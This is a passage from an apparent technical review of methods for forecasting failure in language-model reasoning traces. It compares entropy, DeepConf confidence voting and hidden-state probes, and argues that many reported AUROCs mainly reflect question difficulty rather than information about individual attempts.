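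The labels also describe a model's behavior on a dataset, not individual traces. GPT-OSS-20B was labeled committed on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench but persistent on GSM8K and GPQA.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) gives more direct evidence that some wrong traces are committed. It resampled wrong answers from two Qwen3 base models, starting from 32-token stretches of low or high entropy. Continuations from low-entropy stretches tended to stay wrong, while those from high-entropy stretches were right more often. The test covered only 20 problems per model. If the result holds more widely, an alarm that responds only to high entropy will miss some of the failures that are hardest to recover from.

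Token probabilities from one attempt are also much weaker evidence than agreement among several. On GPQA, *How Language Models Fail* reports a PR-AUC of about 0.42 for the uncertainty measures and 0.78 for agreement among 15 attempts. Combining the two added 0.03 to 0.05.

### Whether the signal comes early or late

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that token confidence best predicted correctness near the end of a reasoning trace. They sampled 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, and trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the confidence values alone. When they gave it 64 tokens at a time, it generally predicted better from windows nearer the end. It also generally predicted better from the last part of a trace than from an opening of the same length.

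This seems to conflict with *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, which reached an AUROC of 0.801 from the first 300 tokens. Differences in task or model can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K. The choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain it either, since the best model in *Tracing Uncertainty* reached an AUROC of 0.788 on full traces with entropy alone.

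Short traces probably explain the 0.801. Only Qwen2.5 0.5B scored above 0.79 on full GSM8K traces, and forecasts improved as the traces went on, so the 0.801 almost certainly comes from that model. Its solutions are short and may be nearly finished by 300 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged about 2,100 tokens on GSM8K in Mallappa's runs, so 300 tokens would be about a seventh of a typical trace.

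The remaining disagreement comes mostly from whether the score has to distinguish between questions or between attempts at the same question. Zhou and colleagues scored different parts of the same traces with the same measure. Early tokens indicated which questions a model was likely to get right. The signal for which attempts at the same question were right was weaker and came nearer the end. *Tracing Uncertainty* and *How Language Models Fail* used one attempt per question, so their early signals may largely reflect question difficulty.

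Results still depend somewhat on the task. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice reading questions with tempting wrong options, Liu and colleagues gained little from using more of the end of the reasoning, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence was only slightly better than chance as a predictor.

A late signal is also less useful because the model has already generated most of the tokens. For four of Zhou and colleagues' five models, the score worked best when measured on the final answer itself, where it can detect a wrong answer but is too late to forecast one.

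### Deep Think with Confidence

The best-known method of this kind is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, designed for settings where a model attempts each question many times and the attempts vote. It measures token confidence, the average log-probability of the k most likely tokens with the sign reversed:

C = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₖ)/k

This value is high when the model assigns most of the probability to one token, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities and very negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 give 1.77, and an even split gives 0.69.

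The live version first completes 16 attempts at a question and records each attempt's lowest average confidence over any 2,048-token window. The strict setting uses a threshold that only the most confident 10% of these attempts would pass, and the lenient setting uses one that 90% would pass. Each new attempt stops as soon as the average confidence in its current window falls below the threshold. The final answer is chosen by a vote among the completed attempts, weighted by confidence. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weight or the number of attempts reaches a limit. Because the threshold comes from other attempts at the same question, the question's difficulty alone doesn't cause an attempt to be stopped.

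With up to 512 attempts, the strict setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a full vote on four mathematics competitions, usually with similar or better accuracy. Part of this reduction came from stopping once the attempts agreed, rather than from successfully forecasting failure.

The highest accuracy came from finished traces. The table compares an unweighted vote among 512 traces with a weighted vote among the 10% with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens.

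| Model | AIME 2025, all | AIME 2025, top 10% | HMMT 2025, all | HMMT 2025, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 82.3% | 87.4% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 80.2% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 99.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each competition has 30 problems, so the rise to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem. On HMMT, DeepSeek-8B gained about four problems, while GPT-OSS-120B lost about one. Fu and colleagues name confidence in wrong reasoning as a key limitation. When Liu and colleagues kept the most confident 10% of only 128 attempts, accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.7% to 74.7%, perhaps because about 13 votes are too few.

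### Confidence or length

The most serious doubt about DeepConf is Mallappa's suggestion that its lowest-window score may mostly measure trace length. Mallappa sampled 16 attempts at each of 500 problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

| Score | Within-question AUROC, MATH500 | Within-question AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter traces ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
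| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

A longer trace has more windows, so the confidence of its lowest window tends to be lower by chance. Confidence also drifts slowly, and a long moving average doesn't smooth that drift away. As MATH500 traces grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of their lowest window fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same traces, which removes the drift but keeps the values, it fell by only 0.15. A fixed threshold in a live monitor therefore acts partly as a soft limit on length.

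Stopping attempts early didn't help either. With half the compute needed to run all 16 attempts, sampling fewer attempts gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 88.4% for the best confidence-based stopping rule. The differences on GSM8K were tiny.

These results come from one small model on fairly easy problems, and many of its traces were shorter than a single window, so they don't refute Fu and colleagues' gains with larger models on harder problems. Those gains would be more convincing with a comparison against choosing the shortest traces.

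Zhou and colleagues have since built a method that uses certainty at the start of a response to decide how many attempts a question needs, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. It reached 79.5% accuracy with 18% of the tokens used by a plain vote among 256 attempts, which reached 78.7%. Most of the benefit is the reduction in tokens, which comes from judging how many attempts each question needs. The gain from weighting the votes varied between models.

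Confidence thresholds may also need resetting when a model works as an agent. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on questions with images under several harnesses (software that lets a model call tools). Long incorrect attempts had low entropy when the model answered directly or used the OpenCode harness. With ZeroClaw, incorrect attempts had higher entropy than correct ones, so a threshold tuned for one setting could favour incorrect attempts in the other.

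## Forecasting from the model's hidden states

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a hidden state of several thousand numbers, but the model derives its token probabilities from the last layer's state alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers each, or about 100,000 numbers per token. Most of that information never reaches the output, so a probe trained on the hidden states might pick up signs of failure that entropy misses. The forecaster needs a copy of the model and a set of labelled attempts to train the probe on.

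### How to build a probe

Nearly all the studies build their probes in the same way:

1. The researchers have a model attempt a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and label each attempt right or wrong by its final answer.
2. They choose a moment to read, such as the last token of the question, the fiftieth token of the trace or the end of the first step.
3. They record the hidden state at that token in one or more layers.
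4. They fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
5. They test the classifier on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

For example, if the hidden state has two dimensions with values (0.3, 1.5), the weights are 2 and −1, and b = 0.5, then the sum is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40. Real hidden states often have more dimensions than there are training attempts. A probe with that many weights can perfectly separate the attempts labelled right from those labelled wrong in its training data, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, or first compress the hidden state to the directions in which it varies most.

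Choosing the layer can also inflate the result. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) picked the best layer for each model by cross-validation on 100 problems, repeatedly training on four-fifths of them and scoring the rest. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chosen layer had an AUROC of 0.92 in this search but 0.72 on 200 new problems.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a stricter procedure. Each of 50 runs held out a random fifth of the tasks, used cross-validation on the rest to choose the layer, and tested the chosen probe once on the held-out tasks. Cross-validation chose layer 30 most often, but in only 16 runs, and all eight candidate layers scored within 0.005 of each other. The exact layer seems to matter little as long as it lies in the upper part of the network.

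Training and test data should be split by question, because attempts at the same question have similar hidden states. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by trace instead, 97.6% of the test traces shared a question with a training trace. Splitting by trace hardly changed the AUROC for predicting correct answers, but for the 4B model it more than doubled the apparent difference in how often the probe missed two types of failure.

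### Before the model writes anything

A probe can forecast failure as early as the end of the prompt, before the model begins its reply. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read the hidden state at the markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probe predicted whether a single attempt would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.84 across three mathematics datasets. A classifier that used only the question's words reached 0.64, and one that used only the question's length reached 0.61.

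All attempts at a question start from the same hidden state, so a probe on that state can't predict which attempt will fail. It can only estimate how hard the question is for that model, which differs somewhat from how hard people find it. Using AMC problems, where students' results measure human difficulty, researchers trained separate probes to predict human difficulty and the model's success rate. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

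Researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort and tried to predict whether a vote among five attempts would be right. Their predictions got worse when the model reasoned for longer.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy of the vote | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network | AUROC, words of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
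| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

One would expect a decline if the outcome depends more and more on what the model goes on to write. The exact numbers are less certain, because they are averages over three datasets, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of those at high effort, so a third of each score in the last row depends on how the classifier ranked two failures. The AMC problems give firmer evidence because the test set has nearly 3,000 of them. On those problems, the linear probe's correlation with the success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort.

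On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, the hidden states added less predictive information beyond the question's wording. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, while the classifier that used only the wording had 0.83. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe had 0.91 and the classifier had 0.86.

These results make it harder to interpret Di Cicco's probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that doesn't reason at length. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so Di Cicco removed its influence by residualization. For each dimension of the hidden state, this means fitting the line that best predicts its value from the length of the prompt, then keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted values:

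residual = h − (α + β · length)

The probe still reached 0.842 on the residuals, so it used more than length. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and length is a poor measure of difficulty. Without a baseline that predicts from the task's wording or difficulty label, this result doesn't show that the hidden state contains more than a good reader could infer from the question.

A better text classifier narrows the gap. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) compared probes with BERT, an older language model that they trained on 10,000 examples per dataset. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong attempts, so guessing would give 50%. On olympiad problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B predicted the outcome correctly 76.4% of the time before the model generated its first token, compared with 69.1% for BERT. Across six combinations of model and dataset,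 the probe's lead ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

*Stop Before You Fail*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports the highest accuracy and also introduced the ConfDiff rule. Its linear classifiers used the hidden state at the question's last token to distinguish questions a model solved from those it failed, with 96.7% to 98.9% accuracy across four reasoning models.

The researchers pooled questions from the AIME, HMMT and AMC contests, which makes correct answers easier to predict because AMC questions are much less difficult than the others. Suppose a model solves 90% of the questions in one contest and 30% in another of the same size. A probe that detected only which contest a question came from would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.81, even though it couldn't distinguish between questions from the same contest.

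Pooling alone can't explain the 97% accuracy, but the test was also very small. It used a fifth of a pool of little more than 100 questions, or about two dozen, so each mistake changes the accuracy by about four points. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes did much worse on thousands of questions, and it would be surprising if accuracy stayed at 97% on a test of that size. Zhang and colleagues warn that the signal may partly reflect difficulty. Consistent with this, the solved questions closest to the classifier's boundary took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as the other solved questions.

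### After the first few tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, read the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at ten points from the fourth token to the 512th. Forecasts from these states already had an average AUROC of 0.84 at the fourth token. The best forecast from entropy and length combined reached only 0.59.

Four tokens hold only about as much text as "Okay, so I have", so nearly all of this signal must come from the question. The questions were 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH dataset, with the middle difficulty level left out. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so knowing only which group a question belonged to would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe found more than this difference, since it reached 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. Some of that may still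 reflect difficulty, because each group mixes two levels.

The token limit also affects what the probe predicts. David stopped every attempt at 512 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model often needs for a hard problem. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 were unfinished when they were cut off, and most of those probably counted as wrong because the model had not yet given an answer. The probe may therefore have largely predicted whether Qwen3-8B could finish within 512 tokens. This is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it is little help in predicting how a trace of 10,000 tokens will end.

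Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, studied much longer traces and tried to forecast one failure, a trace that never ends. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It reached the limit on 43.5% of them and got 11.5% of those right, compared with 96.5% of the problems it finished. A probe that recognised the endless traces at token 50 could save nearly all the tokens they waste.

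The probe at token 50 had an AUROC of 0.615, which is far too low for that purpose. A classifier based on entropy and repeated phrases scored 0.541. Applying the probe later didn't help, and its AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.615 up to token 300. When the researchers tried all 28 layers at token 150, the best reached 0.608. The probe's average lead over the other classifier was 0.035, and a lead that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

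Even an AUROC of 0.615 may overstate how well the probe works, because Oladri and colleagues subtracted every AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so that 0.45 became 0.55. They tested the probe on five groups of about 40 traces each. If they made this replacement in each group separately, a useless probe would score about 0.58 on average.

Whether a trace finished also varied between runs. The researchers ran the same 200 problems twice with the same settings, and 56.5% of traces finished in the first run and 62% in the second. At least 11 outcomes therefore changed, even though the software always took the most probable token. Tiny numerical differences between runs can cause this, and no reading at token 50 could predict whether such a trace will finish. Always taking the most probable token also encourages loops, and DeepSeek advises against it, so the experiment probably produced more endless traces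 than normal use would.

Afzal and colleagues likewise found that later readings often added little. On olympiad problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was right 76.4% of the time before the first token, 76.5% halfway through and 75.9% at the end. But on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the probe's accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. The model's attempts were limited to 512 tokens, so these results don't show how the forecast would change over a long trace.

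### After the first step

Yuan and colleagues compared how well the hidden state at the first reasoning step and the text of that step predict the outcome. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500 problems, a probe on the hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.79, and a classifier trained on the text reached 0.59. The model's stated confidence differed little between wrong and right traces, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5. The researchers conclude that models detect their own errors internally and conceal them.

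That conclusion goes too far. They report that the signal appears before the text contains any error, so at the first step there is usually no error to detect or conceal. The hidden state may just reflect that the problem is hard for the model. The text classifier was also a weak baseline because it only weighed individual words. In Afzal and colleagues' experiments, BERT performed much closer to the probe.

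The samples are also small. The first-step score of 0.79 comes from 89 traces, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.84. Reading the end of the finished trace gave 0.80 on the same 89 traces, but the paper's headline figure for finished traces is 0.95, from 200 problems. If changing the sample can move the score by 0.15, the first-step result needs to be tested on a much larger sample.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, the AUROC was 0.69 after the first step and 0.85 for finished traces. The early signal was therefore weaker in the kind of model that writes long traces. The probe also showed no advantage when Yuan and colleagues compared this model's right and wrong attempts at the same problem, though only 14 problems had both kinds of attempt.

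The best time to read the hidden states may differ even between similar models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores of right and wrong traces were furthest apart at the first step, which would suit an early alarm. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 at the start to 0.38 at the end, so a monitor would have to wait for it to widen.

### At intermediate answers

A long trace often contains several candidate answers, because the model may work out a value, write "wait" or "let me double-check", and then arrive at another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge each answer as it appeared. They used QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

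The researchers split each trace where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash then looked for an answer in each piece and compared it with the correct one. The probe used the hidden state at the piece's last token to predict whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was above 0.7 in nearly every case, and above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME. Its scores were reasonably well calibrated. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of right answers was 1 to 5 percentage points on GSM8K and 8 to 14 on AIME.

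The researchers also read the hidden states before the answer appeared, which makes the task forecasting rather than detection. The table shows how often the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right on MATH after the model had written different fractions of a piece of reasoning.

| Share of the piece written | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 100% | 79% |

Accuracy rose quickly at the start, changed little through the middle and rose again just before the answer. The two rises seem to come from different signals. The early one probably reflects the difficulty of the question or the choice of method, and the late one probably reflects the result of the calculation.

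The probe predicts whether the next candidate answer will be right, but the model's final answer may differ. The model may later correct a wrong candidate or, as Caldarella and colleagues showed, abandon a right one. A low score halfway through a trace is therefore a weaker sign that the attempt will fail than the AUROC suggests. A developer could instead train the probe to predict whether the final answer will be right, but its forecasts would probably be less accurate because they would have to account for everything the model has yet to write.

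The same method worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and the researchers suggest that a model acquires the signal when it learns to reason at length. But Yuan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.81 from Llama-3.1-8B and more than 0.95 from a Qwen model with no special reasoning training. Learning to reason at length may strengthen the signal but doesn't seem necessary for it.

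### Using a probe on a new kind of question

Training a probe requires labelled attempts, and a forecaster often has none for the questions that matter most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how well their probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B transferred. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions. All figures are AUROCs.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
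|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The two easier mathematics sets were nearly interchangeable as training data for the probes. Probes trained on mathematics did only a little better than guessing on logic, although even the probe trained on logic reached just 0.67.

The probes' probabilities transferred worse than their rankings. A probe trained on MATH still ranked answers to AIME problems fairly well, but the average gap between its predictions and the actual share of correct answers grew to 28 percentage points. The probe trained on logic had the highest AUROC of the three on AIME and also the largest gap, 31 points. A monitor that acts on the probabilities would therefore need recalibration for each new kind of question.

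Later evidence is less encouraging, even for GSM8K and MATH. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) used a probe to read the attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier text, of three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters as they judged finished answers. For every model and in both directions, a probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other had a lower AUROC than a probe trained on the test dataset. The token limit and the model's numerical precision also differed between the datasets, so the change in questions may not explain the whole drop. But a probe in practical use would also encounter such changes.

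When the training and test data matched and a reviewer could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe caught more of the errors than the model's own yes-or-no verdict in all six comparisons. The median gain was 7.4 percentage points. With Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the gain was 9.3 points, although the test showed no clear difference in AUROC. A forecaster who will act on only a few alarms should therefore compare probes at that number of alarms.

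### Detecting an error without predicting the failure

A probe can detect an error almost perfectly and still not predict whether the answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built arithmetic problems with two to four dependent steps and replaced the result of an early step with a false one, such as a value that was too high by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They then tested whether probes could distinguish the altered contexts from the originals in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one that they tested both with and without extended reasoning.

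The best layer achieved an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. The probes stayed above 0.91 on a kind of error that the researchers had left out of the training data, so they were not just memorising particular kinds. But the same probes could not distinguish the inserted errors that spoiled the final answer from those that did not (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

This is partly because the researchers trained the probes to recognise an error, and every trace in the second comparison contained one. A probe that scores them all near 1 cannot rank them. The outcome depends on whether the model then uses the false value or recomputes it, and Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiments showed how much that varies between models. Goel and colleagues did not train a probe on the failures themselves, so a different probe on the same hidden states might do better.

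The failure labels may also be unreliable. Without any inserted error, the models in standard mode solved only 23% to 31% of these simple problems, and Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning solved 13%. Such low scores suggest the software cut off or misread some answers. They also leave few problems on which an inserted error could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The result is still a good reason not to treat an error detector as a forecaster, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain no information about recovery.

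### Failures that a correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues ran the largest test of probes on long traces, with 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems by each of two Qwen3 models. Their main probe reads the hidden states of all the steps so far and estimates the chance that the answer is right. At the last step, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. They had decided in advance that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states. The probe's lead was smaller than that for both models.

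They then checked which failures the probe missed, meaning wrong traces to which it gave at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

For the 8B model, the probe missed more than three-quarters of all wrong traces, even though it had access to the whole attempt. It could miss this many with an AUROC of 0.81 because about 83% of the 8B model's traces were right. A calibrated probe's estimate that a trace is right starts near that rate and falls below 50% only with strong evidence. Raising the cutoff to 70% or 80% would catch more failures but also interrupt more good attempts.

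When the researchers compared traces lost partway with near misses, the probe for the 8B model gave the lost trace the higher chance of success in 76% of pairs, so its score is a misleading guide to whether an attempt can still be saved. This may be because a model that has settled on a wrong answer is in much the same state as one that has settled on a right answer, while a near miss still shows some doubt, but the study didn't test this explanation.

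The hidden states do contain information that separates the two types. A second probe, trained on the success rates of rollouts from wrong traces, reversed the order, giving the lost traces the higher score in only 40% of pairs. The two probes differed in more than their labels, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. Still, rollout success rates are probably better training labels than final answers for predicting whether a trace is recoverable, though they take more compute.

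### Locating the point of no recovery

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a "pointer" probe to find the point of no recovery in a finished trace. They compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L, and predicts step f · (L − 1), rounded to a whole number. The fraction f comes from other traces. If f is 0.75, the rule predicts step 14 of a 20-step trace, and the prediction counts as correct if the true point lies between steps 12 and 16.

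On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the probe was correct 46.3% of the time and the rule 46.9%. The researchers trained the probe ten times with different settings, and it was never more accurate than the rule. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe that estimates the continuation value at each step and derives the point from those estimates. It found 40% to 43% of the points, depending on its inputs, compared with 50% for the rule.

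The value estimates were poor. For the 8B model, they were off by an average of 0.126, whereas predicting zero at every step would have been off by 0.109. This comparison is a little unfair because many of the true values are zero, so always predicting zero gives a low average error even though it is useless. But a monitor that restarts a trace when its continuation value drops would depend on these estimates.

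These tests may underestimate what the hidden states contain. A text-alignment error in the software often made the probe read a token several hundred places too early. In about half the traces, the reading for the last step came from an earlier step, and the researchers did not repeat the experiments with the correct positions. The labels were also noisy. Those from 8 rollouts agreed with a more thorough check 64% of the time, and those from 16 rollouts 75% of the time, so even a perfect probe would not have received a perfect score.

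Some results also suggest that the pointer probe picked up something besides length. On about a third of the traces, only the probe or only the rule was correct, each about equally often. An average of five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setting but did not clearly beat it under another. A live monitor couldn't use either method as it stands, because both require knowing where the trace ends.

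## Testing whether a forecast knows more than the difficulty of the question

A forecast can look accurate because it tracks how hard the questions are, even if it contains no information about how a particular attempt is going. Many of the published AUROCs for hidden states and token probabilities could have this weakness, because they compare attempts at different questions.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) describes an extreme case. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and a forecaster uses those rates as the chance of success for each attempt. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they give no reason to prefer one attempt at a question over another.

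That can still be useful, because someone deciding which questions to pass to a human expert mainly needs to know which ones the model tends to get wrong. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately build this knowledge into a confidence score for finished answers. They look up how often the model succeeded on 50 similar past tasks where it had stated a similar confidence, and show it some of that record before it states its confidence again. On agent tasks, withholding the lowest-scoring 10% of results raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

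Knowing a question's difficulty helps much less in deciding whether to abandon an attempt. If a 20% forecast of success reflects only the question's difficulty, a fresh attempt also has a 20% chance. Restarting makes sense only if something has gone wrong in this attempt that may not go wrong in the next.

### Separating questions from attempts

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, divides the pairs of right and wrong attempts behind an AUROC into those that come from one question and those that come from two:

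pooled AUROC = λ · within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) · between-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. A forecaster that uses only the question gives all attempts at it the same score. Every within-question pair is then a tie, which counts as half, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions. It solves the easy question nine times and the hard one once. A forecaster given only the questions scores the easy one higher.

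| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly (a tie counts as half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |

The forecaster scores 90 out of 100, for a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99, and its within-question AUROC is 0.5. It can't identify which of the ten attempts at the easy question failed, even though its pooled AUROC would look excellent in a paper.

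Adding more questions makes the pooled figure even less informative. With 50 easy and 50 hard questions of the same kind, the forecaster still gets 0.90, but only 0.36% of the pairs now come from the same question. If it learned to rank those pairs perfectly and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.002. A common design uses only one attempt per question, which leaves no such pairs.

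Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four confidence measures on nine open models, with 30 attempts per question. The best-calibrated measure was the model's own rating of its answer as 0 or 1. In pairs of attempts at the same question, this rating was higher for the right one only 52% of the time. A measure based on the probability the model gave to the rating "1" was less well calibrated but was higher for the right attempt 62% of the time. It was also the most useful for weighting votes, where 10 weighted attempts matched the accuracy of about 19 unweighted ones. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a forecast can distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

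### How well difficulty predicts on its own

Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt succeeds, using 192,315 public attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems. The forecast for each attempt was the share of the other attempts at the same problem that had succeeded. For 92% of the problems, each attempt had only one other to compare with, so the forecast was whether that one was right. The forecasts used neither the reasoning trace nor the wording of the question, and their AUROC was 0.873.

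The same method reached 0.917 on GPQA, with 256 attempts by Llama-3.3-70B at each of 64 questions. These figures are as high as many reported for probes on hidden states.

The method slightly underestimates how well difficulty predicts success, because it leaves out the attempt being forecast. In the two-question example, each correct attempt at the easy question has eight correct attempts among the other nine, while the single incorrect attempt has nine, so the incorrect attempt gets the higher score. The same happens on the hard question, and the pooled AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81. On the other hand, the pass rate also reflects grading errors, since a wrong reference answer makes nearly every attempt at that problem count as a failure.

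Given the 0.873 result, a pooled AUROC in the 0.80s is no evidence, by itself, that a probe captures information about the attempt. Difficulty still might not explain any particular probe's score, because other studies use different models and questions. A set of questions that are all about equally hard would give a much lower figure than 0.873.

### A rebuilt probe that only recognised questions

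Bulut then rebuilt the closest published example of an early forecast, David's probe, which had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. David used one attempt per question, so the original data can't show whether the probe distinguished between attempts at the same question. Bulut used 256 public attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, and ran the saved text through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states.

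At the fourth token, the rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Bulut ran the within-question test on all attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. These problems accounted for 94% of the failures in the collection. The probe scored 0.496 on them (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was also indistinguishable from guessing at the nine later positions, up to token 512.

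The average weights each problem by its number of failures. Weighting by the number of pairs instead gives 0.515, with an interval that has an upper end of 0.562. This is strong evidence that the probe's early success came almost entirely from recognising the question.

The rebuilt probe's pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token and stayed around 0.55 from the thirty-second, while that of David's original probe stayed near 0.8 for more than 100 tokens. The two studies used different models, and David stopped every attempt at 512 tokens, whereas the public attempts could run to about 32,000. David's probe may have kept some information about whether the model would finish before the cutoff. The rebuilt test therefore explains David's result at four tokens much better than the later results.

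Bulut also tested whether another probe could distinguish between attempts. Subtracting each problem's average hidden state removes most of what identifies the problem. A probe trained on the remainder was still at chance after four tokens. It scored 0.556 after 32 tokens and 0.52 to 0.54 after that, which is far too low to choose between attempts.

Separate probes for each of the 22 problems showed a strong signal in three, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. These three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect the average. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered with little reasoning. The third problem's AUROC of 0.78 is less convincing, because when Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 problems sometimes reached 0.76 by chance.

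### Adding early signals to a baseline

With only one attempt per question, researchers can still test whether a signal improves on a forecast made from the question alone. Bulut set the rules for such a test before looking at the results. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted MATH problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

The baseline forecast used the problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text such as the number of equations, and which model was answering. The second forecast added 15 measures from the first 512 tokens of the trace, including token entropy and how quickly the hidden states changed. On the test problems, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853. The gain of 0.026 had a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.167, so the comparison did not detect an improvement.

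The interval is wide because the test included only 33 attempts. At the interval's upper end, the early signals would raise the AUROC to almost 1. A true gain of 0.05 or 0.10 would be useful in practice, and this test could easily have missed it.

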